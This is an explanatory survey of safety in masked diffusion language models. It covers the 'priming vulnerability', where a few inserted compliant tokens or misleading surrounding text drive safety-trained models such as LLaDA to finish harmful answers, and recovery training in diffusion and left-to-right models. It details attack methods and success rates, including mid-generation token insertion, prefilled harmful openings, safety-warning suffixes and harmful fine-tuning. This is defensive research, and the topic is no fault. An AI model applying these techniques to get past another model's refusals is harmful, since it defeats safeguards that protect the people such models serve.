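# Training diffusion language models to return to safe answers after harmful content appears mid-generation

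## How masked diffusion models write and learn to refuse

A masked diffusion language model is a neural network that writes text by filling in blanks. It starts with a response made up entirely of blanks, guesses all of them at once, keeps a few of the guesses, and repeats until no blanks remain. Most chatbots instead write one word at a time, from left to right. Developers train both kinds of model to refuse harmful requests, but a diffusion model that normally refuses will often finish a harmful answer if it has already settled on a few words of compliance while the rest of the response is still blank. Recovery training tries to fix this by teaching the model to end safely even when its draft already contains harmful text.

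### From a blank response to a finished one

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A masked diffusion model has one extra token, the mask, which marks a position as not yet written. For each request, the software sets up a response of a chosen length, such as 128 positions, with a mask at every position. A network called the mask predictor then takes the request and the current response and calculates a probability for each token in the vocabulary at every masked position. One round of predicting tokens and choosing which predictions to keep is called a denoising step, and the partly filled response between two steps is called an intermediate state.

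The decoder keeps only some of the first round's predictions, because the model makes each one without taking the others in that round into account, and the results tend not to fit together. The decoder masks the rest again, and the next round has more words to base its predictions on.

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, an open model that the main safety studies all use. Its basic decoder removes masks at random positions and at an even pace, so that after step t of T, a share (T − t)/T of the response should still be masked. At step t, the decoder predicts a token for each position that is still masked, then re-masks that position with probability (T − t)/(T − t + 1) and otherwise keeps the token. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2026) gives the re-masking probability as (T − t)/T, which is the overall probability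 that a position is still masked after step t. Re-masking with that probability at every step would remove the masks too quickly.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the response has eight positions and four steps. On average the masks run down like this (the words are invented for illustration):

| Step | Masked before | Chance that a mask goes back on | Masked after | Response after the step |
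|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3/4 | 6 | □ capital □ □ □ □ . □ |
| 2 | 6 | 2/3 | 4 | □ capital □ Australia is □ . □ |
| 3 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | The capital of Australia is □ . □ |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | The capital of Australia is Canberra . (end) |

In step 1, the predictor made a guess for each of the eight positions. Its guess for the sixth may have been "Sydney". The coin toss discarded that guess, and by step 4 the predictor had most of a sentence around the gap and got the word right. If the coin had landed the other way in step 1, "Sydney" would have stayed in the response permanently, and the remaining steps would have built a sentence around it.

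### Committed tokens stay

In standard decoding, a token that the decoder has kept is a committed token, and no later step changes it. In Nie and colleagues' formulation, an unmasked token carries over to the next state with probability one. The mask predictor's input is the request and the current tokens in the response. It receives no step number or record of how those tokens got there, so it treats a token that someone else inserted the same as one the model produced.

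Committed words can prevent a diffusion model from correcting its answer, even in harmless question answering. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) inserted new evidence into half-written responses. In 395 cases on arithmetic problems, the model had committed its answer before the evidence arrived, and the answer never changed. They then tested masking committed words again, using 150 multiple-choice questions and three diffusion models. When correct evidence arrived late, the standard decoder got 41.3% right. Masking only the answer again raised this to 55.6%, and masking the reasoning as well raised it to 96.7%. The committed words around a masked position may therefore already determine what the model writes there.

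Some newer models, such as *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026), let the decoder overwrite committed tokens, but the models in the main safety experiments do not.

### The training loss

Training runs the same game in reverse. Take a real text x₀ of L tokens, draw a masking rate λ evenly between 0 and 1, and replace each token with a mask with probability λ, independently of the others. The mask predictor then has to recover the originals from the damaged text x_λ. The loss is

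$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_\lambda^i = \text{mask}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_\lambda)\right]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, and the indicator **1**[·] is 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, so only masked positions count. Each masked position adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token (cross-entropy), which is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The factor 1/λ balances examples with different masking rates. Without it, heavily masked examples would dominate the sum because they have more terms. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.9 masks about 90 and a rate of 0.1 masks about 10.

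Older fill-in-the-blank models hid a fixed share of each text. Varying the masking rate from 0 to 1 trains the predictor on every stage of generation, from nearly blank to nearly finished. It also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so lowering the loss is a sound way to fit a generative model.

Developers turn the resulting model into an assistant by training it with the same loss on pairs of requests and responses, masking only the response. Nie and colleagues pad short responses with end-of-text tokens and train on the padding as if it were ordinary text. LLaDA thus controls the length of its responses by filling the positions it does not need with end-of-text tokens, which the software then strips out.

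### Other orders of filling in

Random re-masking matches the theory, but decoders often use other rules. The most common alternative, confidence-based re-masking, keeps the predictions to which the model gives the highest probability and re-masks the rest. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also lists left-to-right and right-to-left orders, and a rule that starts with the positions where the model's probabilities are most concentrated. A hybrid divides the response into blocks, fills the blocks from left to right, and uses random or confidence-based filling within each one.

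The choice of decoder can greatly change a model's accuracy. Nie and colleagues tried three decoders on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Switching from random to confidence-based re-masking raised the accuracy of LLaDA's base version, before instruction tuning, from 52.3% to 64.7%, but lowered the instruction-tuned version's from 72.0% to 12.9%. Padding in the training data had taught the instruction-tuned version to predict end-of-text tokens with high confidence, so the decoder filled the response with them. Decoding in blocks of 32 tokens brought accuracy back to 73.8%. For safety, this means that a defence has to work in whichever decoding order the operator picks, and that these models are already unusually prone to predicting end-of-text tokens.

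The number of steps is also adjustable. Yamabe and Sakuma mostly use 128 steps for 128 positions, so the model commits one token per step on average.

### What is different from left-to-right writing

A left-to-right model breaks the probability of a text into a chain, in which each token depends on those before it:

$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

Neither a left-to-right model nor a masked diffusion model normally revises a token after committing it. In a left-to-right model, the committed tokens always form an unbroken opening and influence only the text that follows. A masked diffusion model, however, can commit a token in the middle or at the end while the opening is still blank, and that token influences the positions on both sides.

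Nie and colleagues illustrate this with a test on 496 pairs of famous lines of Chinese poetry, in which models had to give either the next line or the previous one. GPT-4o, a left-to-right model, got 82.7% of the next lines and 34.3% of the previous ones. LLaDA got fewer right overall, but direction made little difference to its scores, which were 48.8% for next lines and 42.4% for previous ones.

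Another difference, which causes trouble in training, is that masked diffusion models have no practical way to compute the exact probability of a response. The model could have filled in the same response in an enormous number of ways, so in practice one has to use a bound or an estimate. A left-to-right model can compute the exact probability by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

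### The models

The main safety experiments use four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Renmin University of China and Ant Group trained LLaDA 8B Instruct from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million request–response pairs, without reinforcement learning. LLaDA 1.5 is the same model after a further round of preference optimisation. Dream 7B began with the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, converted it with 580 billion tokens of diffusion training, then fine-tuned it on 1.8 million pairs.

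The fourth model, MMaDA, handles both text and images, and the safety work uses its MixCoT version. Unlike the other three, it rarely refuses harmful requests. When Yamabe and Sakuma gave each model 100 harmful requests without any attack, the share of harmful answers was 2.0% for LLaDA, 1.0% for LLaDA 1.5 and 79.7% for MMaDA. A defence tested on MMaDA therefore has to teach the model to refuse almost from scratch, as well as make those refusals robust.

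As of late 2026, the largest open diffusion models perform about as well as mid-sized left-to-right models. The 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 (Bie and colleagues) averages 73.5 over 33 benchmarks, against 73.1 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) uses several newer diffusion models that, like Dream, started from left-to-right weights. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA of the same size. Its base version slightly beats Qwen2.5 7B on average, but its instruction-tuned version trails by ten points.

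### How developers teach refusal

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each, and trains on the pairs with the loss above. The model thus practises filling in masked words in refusals, and the visible words around them always come from a refusal, never from a harmful answer. Jeung and colleagues point out that the alignment pipelines of LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream are not public, so it is unclear exactly what went into these models. More fine-tuning does not always help. In Yamabe and Sakuma's experiments, a round of it raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 2.0% to 8.3%, although the results varied a lot between runs.

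Preference optimisation uses two responses to each request, one better and one worse. For a harmful request, the better one might be a refusal and the worse one a compliant answer. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the weights so that the better response gains probability relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. Because a masked diffusion model doesn't give exact probabilities, the developer has to estimate them by masking each response at random many times and averaging the results. These estimates are noisy. With the loss above, Nie and colleagues needed over 1,000 random maskings for a stable figure, though a variant that masks an exact number of tokens each time needed only 128. LLaDA 1.5 was trained with a version of DPO that reduces this noise.

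In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses. A separate network, the reward model, scores each one, for instance on how safe and useful it is, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Nobody has to write the ideal answer in advance, which helps when that answer is hard to specify. The drawback is computing time, because every training step involves generating whole responses. The probability problem also arises here. In the usual set-up, each response starts fully masked, so the model is rewarded for refusing from the start but gets no practice with responses that already contain harmful words.

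### Attack success rate

Researchers test a model's safety by giving it harmful requests, with or without an attack, and passing each final response to a judge. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge rates the response harmful. JBB-Behaviors, a widely used test set, has 100 requests, so each harmful response adds one percentage point to the ASR.

The judge can be a rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase such as "Sorry" as a success, a classifier built to flag unsafe text, or a general model such as GPT-4o with grading instructions. Their results can differ widely. Yamabe and Sakuma tested LLaDA against an attack in which a second model keeps rewording the request. The success rate was 44.3% when graded by GPT-4o, 41.7% by the phrase rule, and 5.0% by the classifier Llama Guard 3. They explain that rewording can make the request so mild that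 the model gives a harmless answer, which a phrase rule wrongly counts as a success. That may well be right about the phrase rule, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o's similarly high figure. Either GPT-4o or Llama Guard 3 must be far off here, and possibly both are.

Figures from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. Jeung and colleagues, using their own test set-up, found that LLaDA answered 14.6% of harmful requests without any attack, seven times the rate that Yamabe and Sakuma reported for the same model. A low rate alone does not show that a model works well, because a model that returned blank text for every request would score zero.

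## Why early harmful tokens shape the final answer

Yamabe and Sakuma named the weakness the priming vulnerability. Affirmative tokens endorse a harmful request or continue an answer to it. If any appear in an intermediate state, the rest of the response tends to be harmful, even in a model with safety training. An intermediate state that contains such tokens is a contaminated state. Plain harmful requests rarely reveal the problem because a safety-trained model usually commits only refusal tokens in reply, so researchers have to insert affirmative tokens themselves to study it.

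### Inserting harmful tokens on purpose

For each of the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, Yamabe and Sakuma had a separate language model write a harmful answer, which people then checked. The model under test starts from a blank response. At a chosen step, called the intervention step, the experimenters replace the model's predictions with the prepared answer. The usual random re-masking then hides most of that answer. The few tokens that remain are committed, and the model fills in the rest itself.

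With 128 positions and 128 steps, an intervention at step 1 leaves one harmful token, and an intervention at step 4 leaves four. The experimenters can therefore control the number of harmful tokens exactly. The tokens come from random places in the prepared answer and are often ordinary words. The table gives the share of final responses that GPT-4o judged harmful, averaged over three runs, for models with no added defence.

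| Intervention step | Harmful tokens (of 128) | LLaDA Instruct | LLaDA 1.5 | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 17.3% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 44.0% | 35.0% | 93.7% |
| 8 | 8 | 68.7% | 62.0% | 94.7% |
| 16 | 16 | 88.7% | 87.3% | 98.3% |
| 32 | 32 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.0% |

A single token makes LLaDA Instruct about eight times as likely to give a harmful answer. Yamabe and Sakuma's headline figure for this case, a rise from 2% to 21%, is within the spread of their three runs. By step 16, all three models give harmful answers more than 80% of the time. MMaDA provides little evidence about priming because it answers most harmful requests even without it.

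The choice of judge matters less here than it did for the rewording attack in the previous section. With one inserted token, LLaDA's rate was 17.3% using GPT-4o as the judge, 19.0% using the refusal-phrase rule and 15.0% using Llama Guard 3. At step 16, the rate was 62.0% using the phrase rule and 80.7% using Llama Guard 3. The rule's list of refusal phrases includes everyday words such as "However", so it will count some harmful answers as safe.

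The top rows of the table are better evidence than the bottom ones. Committed tokens stay in place, so when the intervention happens at step 32, a quarter of the final response is the prepared answer, and the judge is partly grading text that the model didn't write. When it happens at step 1, the model writes 127 of the 128 tokens. The results also don't show that late tokens do more damage than early ones, because a later intervention both inserts more tokens and leaves fewer steps.

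This test assumes an attacker who can intervene in the generation process. Yamabe and Sakuma call that attacker hypothetical, but they also show that someone who can only change the request can exploit the same weakness. Some companies also let users write part of the response, because diffusion models are good at filling gaps in existing text. In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model of this kind, Mercury Edit 2. It gave no harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests when the response started blank. When they placed misleading text before and after the blanks, it gave harmful answers to 70% of one set and 74% of the other.

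### Which words make a refusal less likely

Yamabe and Sakuma tested how an inserted word changes LLaDA's predictions. They placed one word or short phrase in the middle of an otherwise blank response and added up the probability that the model gave to a set of common refusal phrases. They tried 30 insertions with the same harmful request. Words implying that an answer was already under way lowered the probability of a refusal the most. Some words unrelated to the request also lowered it, but openly harmful words did not do so consistently.

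This makes sense because the mask predictor picks words that fit those already in the draft. Refusals are short and seldom have stages, so a word that marks a later stage of an explanation is strong evidence that the surrounding text is an explanation. A harmful word is weaker evidence, because refusals often name the thing they are refusing. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that the unrelated words hardly ever occur in the refusals the model trained on, so a draft containing them is unlike its training data. If this is right, a word's effect depends on how badly it fits into a refusal, however innocent it sounds, and a filter that scanned drafts for dangerous words would miss the most effective insertions.

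One request is weak evidence, but a broader test on JBB-Behaviors gave a similar result. After an intervention at step 4, the probability of a refusal phrase fell close to zero, even though re-masking had chosen the four surviving tokens at random. However, LLaDA's final answer was harmful in only 44% of these cases, so the model often gives a harmless answer even when a stock refusal has become very unlikely.

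Mo and colleagues found that even a safety warning can make harmful answers more common. When the blanks were followed by a warning about the damage that the requested material could do, LLaDA's rate of harmful answers rose from 3% to 36% on one set of requests and from 1% to 29% on another. The rates for Dream and LLaDA-MoE rose from 0% to between 4% and 9%. A warning about what people could do with an answer implies that the answer comes just before it, so the mask predictor fills the blanks with one.

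### Long responses weaken refusals

A model's refusals can weaken in longer responses even when nobody inserts harmful tokens. Yamabe and Sakuma varied the response length from 32 to 512 tokens. When they inserted harmful tokens, length made little difference to the undefended models, which already failed most of the time. Without insertion, the rate of harmful answers rose at 512 tokens. Mo and colleagues also found that harmful answers increased with length, from about 1% at 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024.

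Yamabe and Sakuma's explanation is that refusals are usually short, so a long row of masks looks like a request for a long answer. LLaDA could write a short refusal and pad the rest, as it does with other short replies, but apparently doesn't always. The 14% may underestimate how far the safeguards weaken, because Mo and colleagues also saw text quality collapse at 1,024 tokens, and gibberish doesn't count as harmful. Two studies can report different no-attack rates for the same model because they used different response lengths.

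### Safety training mostly changes the first steps

Jeung and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by measuring how much difference safety training makes at each step. They compared LLaDA Instruct and LLaDA 1.5 with LLaDA's base version, which has had no such training. The base model first wrote harmful responses to 150 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The experimenters then revealed each response one token at a time. Before each token, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave for that position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

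$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{aligned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose the aligned model gives a refusal word a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 1%. Treating all other words as a single outcome gives a divergence of about 3.8.

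The divergence was high in the first few steps and then fell sharply. This happened with both aligned models and in all three decoding orders that Jeung and colleagues tried: left to right, most confident first, and random. Each step revealed more of a harmful response, and after a few steps the aligned model predicted much the same words as a model that had never learned to refuse. Safety training in left-to-right models has a similar flaw because it mainly affects the first few words of a response.

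The collapse probably overstates the problem somewhat. As a text fills up, the remaining words become easier to guess, so any two competent models tend to agree more, whether or not the text is harmful. The comparison also reflects everything else that instruction tuning changed, such as tone and formatting. Still, if safety training had taught these models to object in the middle of a harmful answer, their predictions should have stayed well apart from the base model's, and they did not.

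### What training from a blank response leaves out

Yamabe and Sakuma blame the starting point of ordinary safety training. Training lowers the probability of a harmful response r to a request q when generation starts from a blank response r₀. An attacker is interested in the probability from a contaminated state r_t, which is higher:

$$p(r \mid q, r_t) > p(r \mid q, r_0)$$

Lowering the probability of a harmful response from a blank state doesn't guarantee that the higher probability from a contaminated state also falls. Yamabe and Sakuma measured the probability the mask predictor assigned to prepared harmful responses. Consistent with the inequality, the average log-probability per token in all three models was higher from contaminated states than from a blank one. The gap tended to grow as they inserted more tokens.

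But the inequality alone doesn't explain the failure, because both probabilities could fall together. There has to be some reason for them to come apart, and it becomes visible when one splits the harmful responses by route. Let c stand for the model entering a contaminated state of its own accord. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(c)\,P(\text{harm}\mid c) + P(\text{not } c)\,P(\text{harm}\mid \text{not } c)$$

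Here are some invented numbers for a model before and after ordinary safety training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering a contaminated state | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance of harm from a contaminated state | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of harm otherwise | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Overall chance of harm from a blank response | 20% | 0.19% |

Training has made harmful answers to plain requests about a hundred times rarer, but only by teaching the model to avoid contaminated states. Its behavior once it is in such a state has not changed, and tests that use only plain requests would miss this. An attacker who inserts the harmful tokens directly bypasses the 0.1% chance of the model reaching a contaminated state by itself, and gets a harmful answer nine times out of ten.

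Further training of the same kind would hardly help. If the model learned to recover from every contaminated state, its overall rate of harmful answers would fall from 0.19% to 0.10%, so there is almost no reward for learning to recover. Contaminated states would also be rare in training. They would occur in about one response in a thousand during reinforcement learning from a blank response, and in none during supervised fine-tuning on refusals.

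A low overall harm rate limits the rate from contaminated states, since P(harm | c) can't exceed P(harm)/P(c). In the example, the limit is 0.19% divided by 0.1%, or 190%, which rules out nothing. If the model still entered contaminated states 1% of the time, the same overall rate would imply a limit of 19%. So as a model gets better at avoiding these states, we can infer less from its behaviour on plain requests about what it would do in one.

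Ordinary training does not guarantee that a model will return to a safe answer after harmful tokens appear. But neural networks often generalise beyond the situations they trained on, so safety training that starts from a blank response might still carry over to responses that already contain harmful tokens. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### Where the harmful words are

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) help to answer this in *Beyond Token Positions*. They fixed a short compliant phrase at different places in a blank 128-token response and let the model fill in the rest. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The table gives the share of responses judged harmful.

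| Position of the phrase | LLaDA base | LLaDA Instruct | Dream base | Dream Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3% | 1.3% | 66.5% | 1.9% |
| At the start | 94.6% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 74.1% |
| One eighth in | 93.3% | 71.9% | 88.2% | 31.6% |
| A quarter in | 91.1% | 51.1% | 84.4% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 85.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters in | 88.8% | 29.7% | 70.3% | 5.1% |

LLaDA's safety training has almost no effect when the phrase comes at the start of the response, where the instruction-tuned version does as badly as the base version. The training still prevents most harmful answers when the phrase comes three quarters of the way in, and Dream is barely affected by a phrase placed there. Ordinary safety training therefore carries over to some contaminated states, but least to those where the response opens with compliance.

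Dream's resistance to text near the end may come partly from its origins as a left-to-right model, in which later words could not influence earlier ones. Those origins can't be the full explanation, because LLaDA-MoE doesn't share them and resisted misleading text after the blanks about as well as Dream did in Mo and colleagues' tests. One misleading sentence in that position brought LLaDA's rate of harmful answers to 73%, but LLaDA-MoE's to only 8% or 9%, depending on the set of requests.

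A response can also contain both a refusal and harmful content. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an aligned model opened with a refusal, explained why the request was wrong, and then wrote harmful instructions after the inserted phrase further down. A safety check that only searched the first line for a refusal would have marked this response as safe.

Committed words can also pull a model towards safety. When Wang and colleagues fixed a refusal at the start of the response, the LLaDA base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 86.3% to 7.7%. The same refusal placed three quarters of the way through lowered the rate only to 41.9%. The base model has had no safety training, so these drops come from the model continuing the text already in the response.

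Position also helps explain why studies report different effects from a single token. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, found that fixing one word of agreement at the start of LLaDA's response raised the rate of harmful answers by about 77 percentage points. In Yamabe and Sakuma's test, a random token in a random position raised the rate by about 15 points.

### When the words are committed

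Diffusion models don't have to write in order, so researchers can also vary when a word is fixed without changing its position. Li and colleagues gave LLaDA disguised harmful requests and forced a refusal word into the first position of its response at different points in a 64-step run. The earlier they inserted the word, the more often it prevented a harmful answer. They call this effect denoising-path dependence. A token fixed early can influence more of the response because less of it has already been written.

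Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when the refusal word could be at any position. At a chosen step, they checked whether the model's top prediction for any masked position was a refusal word, and if so, committed it immediately. In the base models, doing this in the earliest steps made answers safer, but doing it after about step 8 had little effect. A weakness of the experiment is that nothing happened if the model wasn't predicting a refusal word at the chosen step. Refusal words mostly appear early in the process, so later interventions may have had less effect partly because there was less often a refusal word to commit.

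The same study suggests why models fail even without inserted text. Wang and colleagues found that in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word had been the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions at some step. The decoder committed a refusal word in only 4% of these answers, compared with 98% of safe ones. Refusal words also remained the top prediction for longer in safe answers, averaging 21 consecutive steps before commitment against 7 in unsafe ones. Because a single top prediction at any of the 16 positions is enough to count, the first figure doesn't show that the model nearly always comes close to refusing. But the results do suggest that many failures happen because a refusal word is the top prediction only briefly and the decoder commits other words instead.

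Brief signs of compliance can disappear in the same way. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that diffusion makes models safer. When they attacked LLaDA 1.5 with optimiser-tuned requests, they saw words of compliance appear in early steps before a refusal replaced them. The attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 50% for a left-to-right model in earlier work. He and colleagues propose that each step brings the response closer to safety by some factor, so any early disturbance fades after enough steps.

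Distinguishing predicted tokens from committed ones resolves most of the apparent contradiction with the priming vulnerability. LLaDA 1.5 can't overwrite a committed token, so the words that vanished were presumably predictions that the decoder had masked again. The proposed rule fails badly for committed tokens. After an intervention at step 16, LLaDA 1.5 has 112 steps left to recover but still gives a harmful final answer 87% of the time.

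### The order of filling in

Decoding order affects safety because it determines which predictions become permanent. In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues compared left-to-right and diffusion sampling and concluded that the sampling method plays a central part in refusals, separately from what the network has learned. They also found that in some harmful responses, the model's internal state had moved partway back towards refusing, with no sign of this in the text.

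Li and colleagues describe more concretely how this can happen. When LLaDA receives a disguised harmful request, it assigns high probabilities to both refusal words and compliance words, at different positions in the response. Confidence-based decoding then masks a refusal word again if it is slightly less probable than the compliance words. On one set of disguised requests, confidence-based decoding produced harmful answers about 10 percentage points more often than a decoder with some randomness in its choices, though the randomness made the text less fluent.

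Mo and colleagues compared six decoding orders, averaging over four models. With a blank response, no order gave more than 2% harmful answers, so testing only that case would miss the effect of order. With one misleading sentence after the blanks, right-to-left decoding did worst on both sets of requests, with 54% and 50% harmful answers, because it starts right next to the inserted text. With text on both sides, left-to-right decoding did worst on one set, at 90%, against 63% for random order. Mo and colleagues attribute the lower figure for random order to the poorer quality of its text, so random order is not much of a safeguard.

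## Recovery training in left-to-right models

Left-to-right models have a simpler version of the same weakness. If someone writes the first few words of a harmful answer, a safety-trained model will often write the rest. Anyone who runs an open model can supply those first words, and some companies' interfaces also let users start the model's reply. Recovery training began as a remedy for this weakness.

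### Safety training a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this weakness "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Safety training changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response but leaves later ones roughly unchanged. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set, 96.1% of its responses opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

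Starting a response with a refusal sharply lowers the rate of harmful answers, even in a model with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had none, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the experimenters started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same words lowered it from 85.4% to 1.0%. Since a base model can already continue a refusal, training only has to teach it to start one, and so can reach a low rate of harmful answers by changing very little.

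A harmful opening, by contrast, makes a harmful answer more likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answers a plain harmful request, but it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when its response began with five tokens of a harmful response and 57.0% of the time when it began with forty. As with contaminated states, this happens because training can make a model very unlikely to start a harmful answer without making it any less likely to continue one.

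Shallow safety training is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, and six weight updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Its predictions for the first few tokens changed the most. When they repeated the attack with a penalty that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's predictions, the rate was only 4.6%. But Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, found that this protects little more than the opening. They fine-tuned a different model on harmful examples with the same kind of penalty, and it gave harmful answers to 5.3% of plain requests and 80.3% of those with a harmful opening.

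### Harmful openings followed by refusals

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on responses that start badly and end well. Each of these recovery examples combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful response h, and a refusal r. The model learns to produce the refusal given the request and the harmful opening. With π_θ standing for the model's probabilities, the training objective is

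$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term rewards refusing after a harmful opening. It doesn't reward writing the opening itself, so the model doesn't learn to produce harmful text. The length of the opening, k, is zero half of the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise is chosen at random from 1 to 100 tokens. The second term trains the model on harmless requests x′ paired with the original model's answers y′, which preserves its ordinary behaviour. Qi and colleagues used only 256 harmful requests and set α to 0.2.

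The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training, with GPT-4 as the judge in the HEx-PHI tests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically tuned request (GCG), HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automatically tuned request (GCG), AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
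| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The attacks in the first two rows use the kind of opening the model trained on, so a large gain there is not surprising. GCG, which needs access to the model's weights and changes only the request, is a more informative test because the training included nothing like it. The gain there was smaller but still substantial. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still make the new model unsafe.

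Recovery examples read oddly because the refusal starts in the middle of a sentence. Qi and colleagues point out that no human annotator would write such text, which is one reason ordinary training data lacks it. Some later work makes the transition smoother. *SafeRI* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, cuts the unsafe response just before the first clearly risky word, then adds a short sentence about stopping, followed by a safe continuation.

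Several findings suggest that training can change the depth of safety alignment. When Qi and colleagues compared their new model with the base version on harmful responses, the two now differed well beyond the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as much in total as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100.

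A model that continues a harmful answer may also have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through a response, and examined the model's internal state there. The further the model was into a harmful answer, the easier it was to distinguish this state from the state in a harmless one. The states at ordinary words in the response gave a much weaker signal.

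### Why later tokens learn so little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, tried to explain why training concentrates on the opening of a response. They started from a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. Once a refusal is under way, the base model can already predict the rest, so there is little left to learn from the later tokens.

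The argument runs as follows. Suppose that after some position t_c, the base model gives every next token in the training response a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε. A network turns scores for each token into probabilities, and when one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely move it. Lyu and colleagues show that the matrix A of these sensitivities satisfies

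$$\|A\|_F^2 \le 1 - p^2 < 2\epsilon$$

where p is the probability of the predicted token. If C is a limit on how fast the scores change with the network's weights, then each late token contributes less than

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient, which is the direction and size of the weight change that training calls for. When ε is small, the early tokens therefore dominate the update. The update leaves the late predictions almost as confident as before, so the same reasoning applies to the next one. Lyu and colleagues extend this to a fixed number of updates, provided the learning rate is small enough. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

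The argument depends on ε being small, but it isn't small in Lyu and colleagues' own measurements. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rises sharply after the first few positions and then levels off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports only a weaker version of the assumption, but argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well.

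That is true, but the theorem then no longer applies. At a probability of 0.5, the limit above is 2C, which is looser than the √2·C limit that holds for any prediction. The gradient of the training loss on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, so it is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.5 for one with probability 0.5. The model thus learns perhaps half as much from a late token as from a completely unexpected one, but a refusal has far more late tokens than early ones. Much of what the model learns from late tokens may be wording rather than whether to refuse, though the theorem doesn't establish this.

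Another, simpler explanation for supervised fine-tuning is that ordinary refusal examples contain no harmful openings to recover from. The gradient argument is more useful for DPO, whose training data does include harmful responses, so one might have expected the model to learn to avoid their later parts too.

### Training on the worst starting points

If models tend to continue what they have begun, a harmful phrase should be dangerous anywhere in a response. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting a refusal off at a random point, adding the start of a harmful answer, and letting the model continue. Like attacks that supply a harmful opening, this one requires control over the model's partial response. The attack worked more than 75% of the time against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it.

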